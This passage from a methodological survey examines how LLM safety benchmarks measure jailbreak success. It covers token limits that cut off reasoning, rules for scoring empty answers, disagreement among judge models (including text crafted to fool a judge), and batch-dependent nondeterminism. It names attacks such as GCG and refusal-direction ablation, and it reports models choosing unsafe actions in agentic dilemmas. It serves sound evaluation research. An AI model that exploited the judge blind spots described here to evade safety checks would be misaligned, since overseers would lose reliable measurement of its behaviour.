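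Benchmarks set very different token limits. JailbreakBench allows 150 tokens by default, compared with HarmBench's 512. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) allows 200, and its refusal detector checks only the first 400 characters, perhaps 70 words. It would not flag the phishing answer above as a refusal, because the apology comes at the end. The study reports how many answers reached the limit in each run, so readers can see how often truncation could have mattered.

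Short token limits save money and can work reasonably well for counting plain refusals, since most refusals come in the first sentence. They are a poor choice for deciding whether an answer is harmful. Beyer and colleagues report that some researchers fix the number of tokens the model generates, while others fix the number the judge reads. They prefer judging the whole answer after the model finishes, because that is what users see. That seems right for ordinary chat models, although a harness still needs an upper limit in case a model never stops.

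### Reasoning that uses up the limit

A reasoning model writes out its thinking between special markers, then gives the answer that users see. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) explains that an ordinary chat model has to decide whether to refuse before its first visible word, while a reasoning model can decide before, during or after its reasoning. Many services hide the reasoning but still count it toward the token limit.

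A token limit copied from an older test can cut the model off before it answers. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes this mistake in detail for capability tests, and *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) gives an extreme example. With reasoning on and a limit of 256 tokens, Qwen3-8B used all 256 on reasoning and produced no answer text, and its accuracy was 8.4%.

Larsen's study ran Qwen 3 8B with its default chat template and a limit of 512 tokens. The published configuration doesn't show whether reasoning was on. If it was, some of the 92.5% of answers the judge labelled as refusals may have been unfinished reasoning.

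OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for developers, warns that a response can hit the token limit before any visible text appears. OpenAI's models may use from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens. The guide recommends initially reserving at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output, which is almost 50 times HarmBench's limit.

The same limit also affects some models much more than others. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection for suicide thoughts?* (2026) tested 17 current chatbots with a limit of 5,000 tokens, including reasoning. These are some of the results:

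| Chatbot | Replies with reasoning | Median reasoning tokens in those replies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 83 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 100% | 210 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 93% | 488 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 811 |
| Kimi K3 | 38% | 1,187 |

With a limit of 512 tokens, more than half of Gemini 3.1 Pro's replies would have ended before the first visible word, while GPT-6 Sol would usually have had more than 400 tokens left for its answer. Models may reason for longer or shorter on other kinds of requests, but giving them all 512 tokens does not leave them equal room to answer.

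The prompt also affects how much reasoning the model does. In *The Copy Ceiling* (2026), a study of question answering with added background text, 42 of 234 answers were empty at a limit of 1,536 tokens. In another group of runs at that limit, 36% to 50% of answers were empty, depending on the added text. With 4,096 tokens and one retry at 8,192, the share fell to between 1.8% and 5.4%. The paper attributes the empty answers to longer or noisier prompts, which lead to longer reasoning. Many attack prompts are also long and noisy, so an attack could look weak in a safety test because it made the model run out of tokens.

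### Safe, unsafe or missing

A harness needs a rule for handling empty answers. Suppose a reasoning model receives 100 harmful requests and gives 12 harmful answers, 48 refusals and 40 empty answers.

| Treatment of empty answers | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Counted as safe | 12% |
| Excluded | 20% |
| Counted as unsafe | 52% |

With a higher token limit, the true rate could be anywhere from 12% to 52%. A phrase list that counts every answer without a refusal phrase as a success would give 52%, because an empty answer contains no refusal phrase. A classifier that checks for harmful content would give 12%.

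*UniSAFE* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle both text and images, counts an empty response as a refusal by the system and includes refusals in its rate of non-harmful results. This makes sense if a safety filter blocked the request. It would be misleading if a reasoning model ran out of tokens before answering, because the empty response would be counted as a safe refusal. Under the same rule, a test of harmless requests would count empty responses as over-refusals, so the model would seem both safer and less helpful than it is.

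Excluding empty answers avoids both errors but skews the sample, because it removes the prompts that made the model reason longest. The chatbot study on suicidal thoughts excludes them from its analysis of content and reports them separately. The token limit didn't cause all of them, since 44 empty replies, 31 of them from Gemini 3.8 Flash, came back before reaching it. A harness should therefore save the reason each answer stopped, which most services return with the response.

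*ManagerBench* (2025) treats a missing answer as an error. In its management dilemmas, models choose between two courses of action, one of which is always safe. A version of Gemini with bounded reasoning gave no usable choice in 44.51% of cases, compared with 0.20% for the unbounded version. The researchers think the bound was probably responsible and advise caution with that model's results.

In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026), which tests groups of cooperating models, a short limit seems to have made a model look less safe. The researchers ran OpenThinker3-7B with two limits:

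| Token limit per answer | Valid answers | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|
| 4,098 | 3.8% | 99.5% |
| 32,768 | 55.9% | 70.5% |

If both percentages cover the same answers, most of the "unsafe" choices at the lower limit must have been answers that the scoring program couldn't read. Raising the limit cut the measured rate of unsafe choices by 29 percentage points without any change to the model. Even at the higher limit, OpenThinker3-7B chose unsafely most of the time, and Qwen3.5-9B did so in 93.2% of cases.

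### Giving models enough room

The simplest remedy is a much higher token limit. In *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (2026), three models produced 45,000 responses with a limit of 65,536 tokens, and only 31 reached it. At least 25 of those ended in a loop of exactly repeated text, so more tokens would probably not have helped. For the model that wrote the most, 99% of responses were shorter than 22,804 tokens. These were capability tests, but the results suggest that a limit of around 25,000 to 30,000 tokens would let nearly every answer finish. Most answers are much shorter than the limit, so raising it adds less computation than one might expect from the size of the increase.

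Another remedy is to force an answer. *CaseScope* (2026), a medical benchmark, interrupts a model that has used its 4,096 tokens, adds a sentence telling it to answer now, and allows up to 512 more tokens. Qwen3.5-9B needed this for 34.7% of its responses. Forcing works well for medical multiple-choice questions but is riskier in a safety test, because the added sentence pushes the model to answer when it may still be reasoning about whether to refuse.

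*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) measured a refusal signal at 100 points along the reasoning of several models, including Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. In all of them, the signal was high at the start, fell in the middle and recovered toward the end. A model forced to answer halfway through its reasoning might therefore comply with a request it would have refused after finishing. This is a guess from internal measurements, and testing it directly would require interrupting the same models at different points and comparing their answers.

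Whichever limit evaluators choose, they should report enough for others to see its effect. *Inference for Reasoning Models* recommends publishing the limit, the distribution of answer lengths, the share of answers that reached the limit and the stopping conditions. It also recommends choosing the limit by raising it on a separate set of prompts until almost no answers are cut off and the score stops changing. For reasoning models, evaluators should report the numbers of reasoning and answer tokens separately where possible. In *Reducing the Safety Tax*, each model may generate up to 16,384 tokens, but the harness removes the reasoning and the judge reads at most 1,024 tokens of the visible answer.

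Evaluators have less control over how much a model reasons. According to OpenRouter, Claude Opus 4.7 no longer accepts a fixed number of reasoning tokens. Users choose an effort level instead, and the model adapts its reasoning to the task. OpenAI offers similar levels, with defaults that differ between models. Effort levels belong in the run configuration, but a recorded level may not have reached the model. OpenRouter ignored its general effort setting for Claude 4.6 and newer models until 22 June 2026, when it began passing the setting on. A researcher who ran the same configuration file in May and July could therefore have got different amounts of reasoning from the same model.

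Agents work through a task in many steps, so tests of them can also limit the tokens used across the whole task. With Opus 4.7, Anthropic introduced "task budgets", which let developers guide how many tokens the model uses on a task. An agent that runs out of tokens halfway through a harmful task hasn't refused it, so the harness should record whether the agent declined, failed or ran out of tokens.

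## Experiments on the judge that scores the answers

A model's score depends on who or what judges its answers, even when every answer is complete. Researchers can test the effect of the judge separately by saving a set of answers and scoring them with several judges. Any difference in the attack success rate then comes from the judges.

### Four kinds of judge

The simplest judge searches an answer for phrases from a list. It counts the answer as a refusal if it finds one and as a successful attack if it doesn't. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) tested a common list of 37 phrases, which includes "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", but also "never", "is not" and "Hello!". With this list, harmful instructions that contain the word "never" count as a refusal, and a harmless joke with none of the phrases counts as a successful attack.

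Trained classifiers learn the task from labelled examples. They differ in their inputs and in what they detect. HarmBench's classifier takes the request and the answer, and checks whether the answer is a clear instance of the requested behaviour. Meta's Llama Guard 3 also takes both, but checks whether the text is unsafe. OpenAI's Moderation service scored only the answer in this study, and it has no category for misinformation.

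The grading instructions for a prompted language model range from a single sentence asking for a harm rating to a long list of rules. Human annotators can handle cases that the rules don't cover, but they are slow and have gaps in their knowledge. Wan and colleagues note that an annotator who knows how to program can tell whether malicious code would work, but may accept an invented claim about an unfamiliar country.

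### Borrowed definitions of harm

Wan and colleagues also reviewed how researchers choose among these judges. In June 2025, they searched major AI, language-technology and human-computer interaction venues for papers on red teaming, or attacking a model to find its failures. Of 433 papers, 76 met their criteria.

Sixty-six of the 76 papers reported an attack success rate. But only five papers defined harm themselves, while 23 took a definition from earlier work, 18 left the definition to the judge model, and 23 gave none. To judge the answers, 39 papers used trained classifiers, 35 used prompted models, 14 used phrase lists and 13 used human annotators, often in combination.

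Papers that borrow the same definition are easier to compare. But when a paper names only the judge, readers have to work out the definition from a prompt or a classifier's training categories. The counts cover papers that describe their work as red teaming, and may not hold for industry reports or for work on jailbreaks that uses other terms.

### Eight judges, the same answers

Wan and colleagues ran two attacks on Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using all 520 AdvBench requests. One attack was GCG, the automated prompt search from earlier sections. The other, refusal-direction ablation, suppresses refusals by changing the model's internal activity. Eight judges each scored all 2,080 answers.

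The first author also labelled the 1,040 GCG answers, without seeing the judges' verdicts, and found 48 successes. The table shows the attack success rates for GCG and each judge's errors against those labels.

| Judge | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Successes missed (of 48) | False alarms (of 992) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | 4.2% | 5.0% | – | – |
| Phrase list | 6.7% | 6.3% | 7 | 27 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.7% | 5.8% | 3 | 20 |
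| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | 21 | 6 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% | 35 | 45 |
| GPT-4o, scale of 1 to 5, no criteria | 4.6% | 4.6% | 16 | 16 |
| GPT-4o, safe or unsafe, no criteria | 4.4% | 5.2% | 10 | 12 |
| GPT-4o, scale of 0 to 10, with criteria | 6.3% | 6.2% | 7 | 24 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, with criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% | 9 | 8 |

A judge can get the overall rate right and still misjudge many answers. GPT-4o with the 1 to 5 scale flagged 48 answers, as many as the annotator, but 16 of them were false alarms. OpenAI Moderation's rate for both models together was 5.6%, not far from the annotator's 4.6%, although it found only 13 of the 48 successes.

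Plain accuracy is just as misleading here, because a judge that rejected every answer would agree with the annotator 95% of the time. Wan and colleagues therefore use Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance. It is 0 for the judge that rejects everything and 1 for perfect agreement. The eight judges' scores ranged from 0.21 for OpenAI Moderation to 0.81 for GPT-4o with yes-or-no criteria.

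The choice of judge also affected which model looked safer, so papers using different judges could publish opposite rankings. The annotator found little difference between the two models ($p = 0.66$), and six judges put them within one percentage point of each other. HarmBench's classifier rated Llama 2 as more vulnerable, while OpenAI Moderation rated Llama 3 as more vulnerable. Only OpenAI Moderation's result remained significant after correcting for multiple comparisons, so the HarmBench gap could be due to chance.

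The two gaps have different causes. HarmBench's classifier missed 16 of the 26 successes against Llama 3, mostly answers to misinformation requests, but only 5 of the 22 against Llama 2. OpenAI Moderation wrongly flagged 34 of Llama 3's answers, 32 of which contained a refusal phrase. Most were refusals to help make bombs or other weapons, and the service seems to have flagged them because they mentioned the weapon.

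Judges sometimes disagree because they define harm differently. When asked for fake news, Llama 3 wrote an absurd story about pirates who demand a victim's underwear. Llama Guard 3 and OpenAI Moderation flagged it for violence, while HarmBench's classifier and the yes-or-no judge with criteria treated it as parody. Wan and colleagues distinguish between whether a model did what the request asked and whether the result could cause harm. Their annotator applied different tests depending on severity. Steps towards a weapons or hacking goal counted even if they wouldn't work, but fake news had to be plausible enough to do damage.

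GCG rarely worked in this experiment, so its success rates differed little between judges in absolute terms. Refusal-direction ablation usually worked, and its success rate on Llama 3 ranged from 65.8% under OpenAI Moderation to 97.1% under the 0 to 10 judge. Ablation scored far higher than GCG under all eight judges, but the estimated gap ranged from 58 to 91 percentage points. A poor judge can therefore still rank a strong attack above a weak one, but it may misestimate the size of the difference.

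The human labels come from one person, who wrote the labelling rule after a pilot round, and another annotator might label some answers differently. The experiment covers two older models and one English dataset. Llama Guard 3 also ran without the list of hazard categories in its official prompt, so its errors may not represent normal use. These limits make it hard to say which judge is best, but they don't affect the finding that judges disagree on identical text.

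### Where to put the cutoff

A judge that returns a rating needs a cutoff to turn it into a success or a failure. Wan and colleagues counted a rating of 3 or more on the 1 to 5 scale as a success, which gave an attack success rate of 4.6%. Counting only a 5, as some papers do, reduced the rate to 1.3% on the same ratings and lowered kappa from 0.65 to 0.31.

Changing the cutoff for the 0 to 10 judge had little effect on the rates, which stayed between 5.6% and 6.2%, because most of its ratings were close to 0 or 10. An evaluator can plot the ratings before choosing a cutoff to see whether the choice will make much difference.

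A judge whose ratings don't separate harmful answers from harmless ones will classify them poorly at any cutoff. A standard measure of this separation is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that a randomly chosen harmful answer gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives 0.5. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger et al., 2026) reports values between 0.48 and 0.64 for JailJudge on answers from Llama-3.1-8B, depending on the attack.

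### Judges on the hardest answers

Those figures come from an audit with 6,642 human labels. Schwinn and colleagues ran five attacks on four models with 100 HarmBench requests and kept only the answers that an automated judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged as harmful. They labelled 2,370 answers themselves and paid other people to label the rest. The scale ran from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and 3 or more counted as harmful.

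People rated only 1,437 of the flagged answers, or 22%, as harmful. (The paper gives 22% as the share of harmless answers, but it also reports that counts fall from level 1 to level 5, which fits 1,437 being the number of harmful ones.) On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the four judges tested did only slightly better than guessing. HarmBench's classifier was right on as few as 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to unmodified requests.

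The "slightly better than guessing" result comes from a deliberately hard sample, since filtering with StrongREJECT removed the plain refusals that almost any judge gets right. Data from Wan and colleagues show how much such a filter can matter. Their eight judges agreed on 928 of the 1,040 GCG answers and split on the other 112. OpenAI Moderation matched the annotator on 92% of all answers, but on only about a third of the disputed ones. HarmBench's classifier matched the annotator on 97% of all answers and roughly 80% of the disputed ones.

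The result still matters because the answers that a judge flags make up the attack success rate. Schwinn and colleagues correct for false alarms by multiplying the rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that people also rated harmful. On Gemma-3-1B, an attack that makes up to 10,000 tries per request had the highest rate before this correction and the lowest after it. With so many tries, even a small false-alarm rate is likely to produce a false success.

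This correction can only lower a score. Schwinn and colleagues didn't label any of the answers that StrongREJECT judged safe, so they can't estimate how many harmful ones it missed. They also suggest collecting several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first. If 22% of flagged answers are truly harmful and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one is harmful rises from 22% with one flagged answer to about 92% with ten. In practice the chance with ten is probably lower, because a judge that wrongly flags one answer to a request will often wrongly flag similar ones.

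### The style of the answer

An answer's style can also change a judge's verdict. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) took 100 answers that people had already labelled, half of them as harmful. They had a language model rewrite each answer in three styles without changing its meaning. New human labels matched the original ones in at least 99% of cases. The table shows how many of the 50 harmful answers each judge missed.

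| Judge | Original | Bullet points | News report | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 6 | 7 | 12 | 18 |
| ShieldGemma | 25 | 24 | 26 | 35 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| WildGuard | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |

When answers were written as stories, the HarmBench classifier missed 36% of the harmful ones, up from 12%. It also raised fewer false alarms, and together these changes lowered the measured attack success rate from 55% to 39%, while the true rate stayed at 50%. Two equally unsafe models could therefore get very different scores if one writes more of its answers as stories. The change for WildGuard is less certain, because five extra misses out of 50 could be chance. Eiras and colleagues also found that text written to mislead a judge could make WildGuard classify every harmful answer as safe.

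An apology can have a similar effect. According to Schwinn and colleagues, *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) found that an apologetic opening alone shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%.

A judge's published error rates may not hold for answers from a new model or attack. On answers in their original style, HarmBench's classifier missed 12% of harmful answers and wrongly flagged 22% of harmless ones. In Wan and colleagues' experiment, the same classifier missed 44% and wrongly flagged 0.6%. These results don't contradict each other, because the answers and the annotators' rules differed.

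### Judges that keep to their own definition

An evaluator can write a definition of harm into a prompted judge's instructions. *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges follow such instructions. Thirteen judges were given a standard safety policy and two altered versions. One altered version classified all mentions of self-harm as safe and all sexual content as unsafe. The other classified even neutral information about a sensitive topic as unsafe.

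On 779 requests in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, the judges changed about 5% of their verdicts when the altered policies required changes to more than 15%. Removing the policy hardly affected accuracy. The judges appear to rely mostly on the idea of safety they learned in training.

Most of them could follow an unfamiliar policy when it didn't conflict with that training. When told that only mentions of ball sports were unsafe, most judges classified over 95% of a set of sports texts correctly. Replacing the labels "safe" and "unsafe" with "1" and "2" more than doubled how often judges changed their verdicts in response to the altered policies. But when judges assessed the answers to the multilingual requests under the stricter policy, the neutral labels cut balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on safe and unsafe items) from 68.4% to 49.4%.

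The main results concern users' requests, but a harness usually judges answers, for which the problem looks milder. On the multilingual data, balanced accuracy fell from 72.6% under the standard policy to 68.9% under the policy on self-harm and sexual content. On a smaller English dataset about recent slang and events, it rose from 65.7% to 66.8%. An evaluator who writes a custom definition should still test the judge on examples where the custom and standard definitions lead to different verdicts. Ordinary validation data contain few such examples, so a judge that ignored the custom definition would pass.

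### What a judge entry has to fix

A judge's name in a registry identifies a measurement only if the entry specifies the model, the prompt, the cutoff and the amount of text the judge reads.

Reproducing a score requires the exact version of the judge model, because a company can change which model a name refers to. Wan and colleagues used the default model of OpenAI's Moderation service in May 2026, and a later run might use a different one. For a prompted judge, the prompt also matters. GPT-4o raised between 8 and 24 false alarms depending on which of their four prompts it was given, though the prompts also had different rating scales. Alloula and colleagues found that rewording a prompt without changing its content hardly affected most judges' accuracy, which suggests that the criteria and the rating format matter more than the phrasing.

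The length of the judge's input can affect the score but is easy to overlook. Wan and colleagues gave HarmBench's classifier only the first 1,500 characters of each answer, or roughly 375 tokens of English. An answer of 512 tokens would lose about a quarter of its text, and the classifier would not see any harmful content near the end. Another harness could run the same classifier with the same prompt on the whole answer and get a higher score.

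JudgeZoo warns users when they depart from a published set-up, which can catch some of these differences. According to *AdversariaLLM*, earlier studies often used their own prompts or cutoffs. JudgeZoo also has separate entries for the prompted and trained StrongREJECT judges and for two generations of Llama Guard, so a user can't confuse them.

A warning on the screen helps only the person running the test, so a harness should save it with the scores for anyone who reads the results table later. A judge can also be inaccurate without triggering a warning. StrongREJECT is a published judge with a standard implementation, yet people disagreed with most of its positive verdicts in Schwinn and colleagues' sample.

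### One fixed judge or several

HarmBench and StrongREJECT each prescribe a single judge, which makes results easier to compare across papers. A judge that makes mistakes can still give valid comparisons, as long as it makes them equally often for every model. Wan and colleagues found that HarmBench's classifier did not meet this condition, as it missed 23% of the successful attacks against Llama 2 and 62% of those against Llama 3. A fixed judge is safest for comparing similar answers, such as those from two versions of one model, but even then a change in writing style could affect the score.

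Wan and colleagues recommend that researchers consider reporting results under more than one judge when they compare models or attacks. A ranking that holds under judges from different families is less likely to depend on one classifier's blind spot. If the ranking changes, readers know not to rely on it.

Combining the verdicts into a single vote is less useful, because judges tend to make the same mistakes. Schwinn and colleagues looked at answers that all but one of their judges had labelled wrongly. The remaining judge was right on only 17% to 30% of these answers, depending on the judge, compared with 51% to 59% overall. If the judges' errors had been independent, its accuracy would have stayed about the same. For several types of request, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong.

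Running several judges also lets an evaluator publish whichever score looks best. Naming the main judge before the run prevents this, and people can still use a second judge from another model family to find disputed answers to check. In Wan and colleagues' experiment, reading the 112 disputed answers would have taken about a tenth of the work of labelling everything. It would have settled 39 of the 48 successes, and at most three more were among the answers that all eight judges rejected.

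People also need to read some of the answers on which the judges agree, and the sample may have to be large. If an annotator checked 100 of the 918 answers that every judge rejected and found nothing harmful, as many as 3% of the 918 could still be harmful. That would be about 28 missed successes, more than half the number the annotator found in the whole set.

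## Why the same configuration can give different answers

Even under greedy decoding, two runs with the same configuration often produce different text. This is because rounding errors depend on things the configuration usually leaves out, such as how many other requests the server is handling.

### From a rounding error to a different answer

To score each possible next token, a model adds long lists of numbers. Computers store these numbers with limited digits and round after each addition, so the order of addition can change the total. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li et al., 2025) gives an example in BF16, a common 16-bit format. Adding 0.0016 to 0.0027 and then adding 1 gives 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 and then adding 0.0027 gives exactly 1, because BF16 has no number between 1 and 1.0078. In FP32, which uses 32 bits, both orders give the same total.

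An invented example shows how the order of addition can turn a refusal into a harmful answer. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. The score of the token that starts a refusal is the sum of eight numbers, 1.00 followed by seven 0.004s. The token that starts a harmful answer scores 1.01 whatever the order.

| How the software adds the eight numbers | Refusing token | Complying token | Greedy choice |
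|---|---|---|---|
| Large batch: one processor core adds all eight from left to right | 1.00 | 1.01 | Comply |
| Small batch: two cores add four numbers each, then combine their totals | 1.02 | 1.01 | Refuse |

The exact total is 1.028, so the refusing token should win. In the first row, each 0.004 is too small to change the 1.00 and disappears in the rounding. In the second row, one core first adds four of them together, and their total of 0.016 is large enough to change the 1.00.

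The order changes because servers process requests in batches to keep their graphics processors (GPUs) busy. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *CoRun* that the software may split a single sum across several cores when a batch is small, so that none sits idle, but can give each core whole sums when the batch is large. Requests constantly join and leave the batch, so the arithmetic for one prompt depends on other users' traffic.

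Yuan and colleagues, among others, attribute the changing order of addition to the timing of parallel threads, but Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) disputes this. A GPU that multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times gave identical results every time. A server would also return the same answers if it received exactly the same batches, but batches include other people's requests, which a user can't control. The remedy is to make the order of addition independent of the batch size.

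A small change in the scores affects the text only when two tokens are nearly tied. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, a run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The two answers then continue from different text, so they usually diverge further. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests on Llama-3.1-8B one at a time and again in changing batches. The two versions of an answer typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but hardly at all after the first difference.

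Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen3 model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens. They first differed at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

A refusal usually comes in the first few words of a response, so most of these differences should appear too late to affect whether the model refuses. If the model reasons at length before answering, there are many more points where two possible next tokens are nearly tied and a rerun could pick the other one.

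### How far the scores move

Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 set-ups, combining two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. The table shows the standard deviation of accuracy on two mathematics tests across the 12 set-ups, in percentage points.

| Model | AIME'24, BF16 | AIME'24, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
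| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

The first two are reasoning models. The standard deviation of 9.15 points is large for a method with no random draws, since tossing a coin for each of the 30 problems in AIME'24 would give 9.1. The same model's score varied by only about a point on the much larger MATH500, even though the text of over 90% of its answers there differed between set-ups in BF16. In FP32, the text of 2.2% of them differed.

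For safety scores, the most direct evidence comes from *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026), which compared answers to the same prompts under different batch conditions at temperature 0. On three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, automated scoring found that 0.51% of safety labels changed, compared with 0.14% on capability questions. Kadadekar then read 63 of the changed cases and found only 17 real changes in behaviour. Most of the others were scoring errors, such as counting a reworded refusal as a change. The corrected rate was about 0.16%.

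An extension to 15 models found that between 0% and 2.39% of labels changed, depending on the model, and safety labels were no longer more likely to change than capability labels. Of the changes between refusing and complying, 159 went towards refusal and 81 towards compliance. On a benchmark with 400 prompts, 0.16% is less than one prompt and 2.39% is about ten, and some of those ten changes would cancel out. These rates are well below the 5% to 12% of prompts that changed label at temperature 0 in Larsen's experiment, which left more room for disagreement because it used five answers per prompt and a three-label judge.

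Kadadekar also tested the cause by rerunning 55 cases that had changed before. Twenty-two changed again with standard software, and none changed with a mode that fixes the order of addition. This is good evidence that batch-dependent rounding caused the changes, but it doesn't show how common they are, because the test included only such cases. The study has one author, and one person did the manual review.

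Models whose text changed most often also tended to change labels most often, with a correlation of 0.91 across the 15 models. An evaluator can therefore screen a model for label changes by counting the answers whose text changed, before paying for a judge.

### Padding in batched runs

Batching can change answers through padding as well as rounding. Prompts in a batch have different lengths, but the software usually handles them as a rectangular table, so it fills the shorter rows with padding tokens. It then has to make the model ignore the padding and count positions from the first real token. If it gets either step wrong, the model in effect processes a different prompt.

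*AdversariaLLM* reports a test of whether Llama 3.1 8B gives the same answers when prompts of different lengths are run together as when each is run alone. The test used greedy decoding and answers of up to 256 tokens. With prompts run together, Hugging Face's standard generation function reproduced the answer from the prompt run alone 19% of the time, while the AdversariaLLM toolbox's own function reproduced it 71% of the time.

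The paper attributes the problem to batches of unequal length and calls the differences much larger than rounding would produce, but it doesn't trace the exact fault. It also reports that some models on Hugging Face come with incorrect padding tokens, which is a plausible cause. A second comparison gives the average number of tokens that matched before the first difference:

| Model | Standard function | AdversariaLLM |
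|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B R2D2 | 0.45 | 109.95 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.50 | 52.85 |
| Llama 2 7B | 23.30 | 52.15 |
| Ministral 8B | 23.05 | 40.95 |
| Qwen2 7B | 23.70 | 30.15 |
| Phi-3-mini | 54.50 | 45.55 |

Rounding doesn't easily explain the Zephyr result. With an average of 0.45 matching tokens, more than half of the answers must have differed at the first token. The new function did slightly worse than the standard one on Phi-3-mini, so it doesn't help with every model.

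The two sets of figures for Llama 3.1 are inconsistent. If 71% of answers had matched for all 256 tokens, the average match would be at least 182 tokens, not 53. The paper doesn't explain the difference, so the exact size of the improvement is uncertain, although the new function does better in both comparisons.

Neither comparison measures attack success rates, but a padding error that changes the first few tokens is more likely to affect a refusal than a rounding error that changes the output 100 tokens later. The padding error can repeat exactly from run to run, so rerunning the test may not reveal it. A harness developer can look for it by running a few prompts of different lengths, first alone and then in one batch, and checking how early the answers diverge.

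### What deterministic software costs

Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the GPU's arithmetic routines to add numbers in the same order for every batch size, a property called batch invariance. With these routines, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running language models, have since added deterministic modes based on the same idea.

These modes are slower because they give up the freedom to choose the fastest way of splitting each sum.

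| Source | Test | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab, 2025 | 1,000 short answers from Qwen3-8B in vLLM | 42 seconds instead of 26 |
| LMSYS, 2025 | Qwen3-8B in SGLang | 34% more time on average |
| Gond and colleagues, 2026 | 11 simultaneous requests in SGLang | 415 tokens per second instead of 931 |
| Zhao and colleagues, 2026 | Three large models in a vLLM-based system | Up to 74% fewer tokens per second |

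The SGLang developers' own figure comes from LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), which recommends deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. In Gond and colleagues' test, only one of the 11 requests needed a deterministic answer, but the mode slowed all of them. That would be a serious problem for a commercial service. For a safety test with a few hundred prompts on the evaluator's own machines, taking twice as long is usually acceptable, although it would be a bigger problem for attacks that make thousands of queries per prompt.

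Faster methods are in development. Zhao and colleagues process each prompt separately, then keep the batch at a constant size during generation by filling empty places with padding. This raised throughput by 15% to 324% compared with batch-invariant routines. Gond and colleagues generate text at normal speed, recheck it in blocks of fixed size, and redo the part after any mismatch. More than half of their requests needed no redoing.

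In SGLang's deterministic mode, a user can also attach a seed to each request, so that the same prompt and seed give the same answer even above temperature 0. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* lists this feature for all three attention routines that the mode supports. An evaluator can therefore sample answers at a realistic temperature and still reproduce every one.

The vLLM mode is still in beta, according to the *Batch Invariance* page of vLLM's documentation. It first required NVIDIA H-series or B-series GPUs, but now also runs on some older NVIDIA GPUs and on AMD and Intel hardware. The developers have tested it on models as large as DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b.

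Users should still check that the mode works on their own set-up by sending the same prompts in batches of different sizes and comparing the answers. In *Batch-invariance*, Yang, In and Zhang (2025) tried vLLM's first version of the mode on several small models, and none gave batch-invariant results. Theirs is a preliminary student report, and they didn't test the model that the developers had used.

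Two teams that use the same configuration file and a deterministic mode can still get different answers if their machines differ. Zhao and colleagues promise identical answers only with the same hardware, software, number format and division of the model across GPUs. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, presented in 2026, describes differences in that division as an open problem for existing batch-invariant routines.

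Higher precision helps more in that situation. The 2.2% of answers that differed in FP32 came from a comparison across GPU types, numbers of GPUs and batch sizes. FP32 takes roughly twice the memory and running time of BF16, and it doesn't guarantee identical answers. Yuan and colleagues also tested a compromise that stores weights in 16 bits and calculates in 32. It used 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of answers differed.

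### Hosted models change over time

With a hosted model, the evaluator usually can't choose the batch size, GPU or number format. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work that ran hosted models repeatedly with settings meant to be deterministic, and the best and worst task scores differed by up to 70%. That figure is an extreme, and the gap grows with the number of runs, but a hosted model can clearly vary more than the experiments on local machines suggest.

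The weights and hidden instructions can also change while the model's name stays the same. A dated version name reduces this risk if the company keeps that version fixed, but other parts of the service can still change. Once the company retires the version, outsiders can't collect new answers from it, whereas they can keep running weights they have downloaded.

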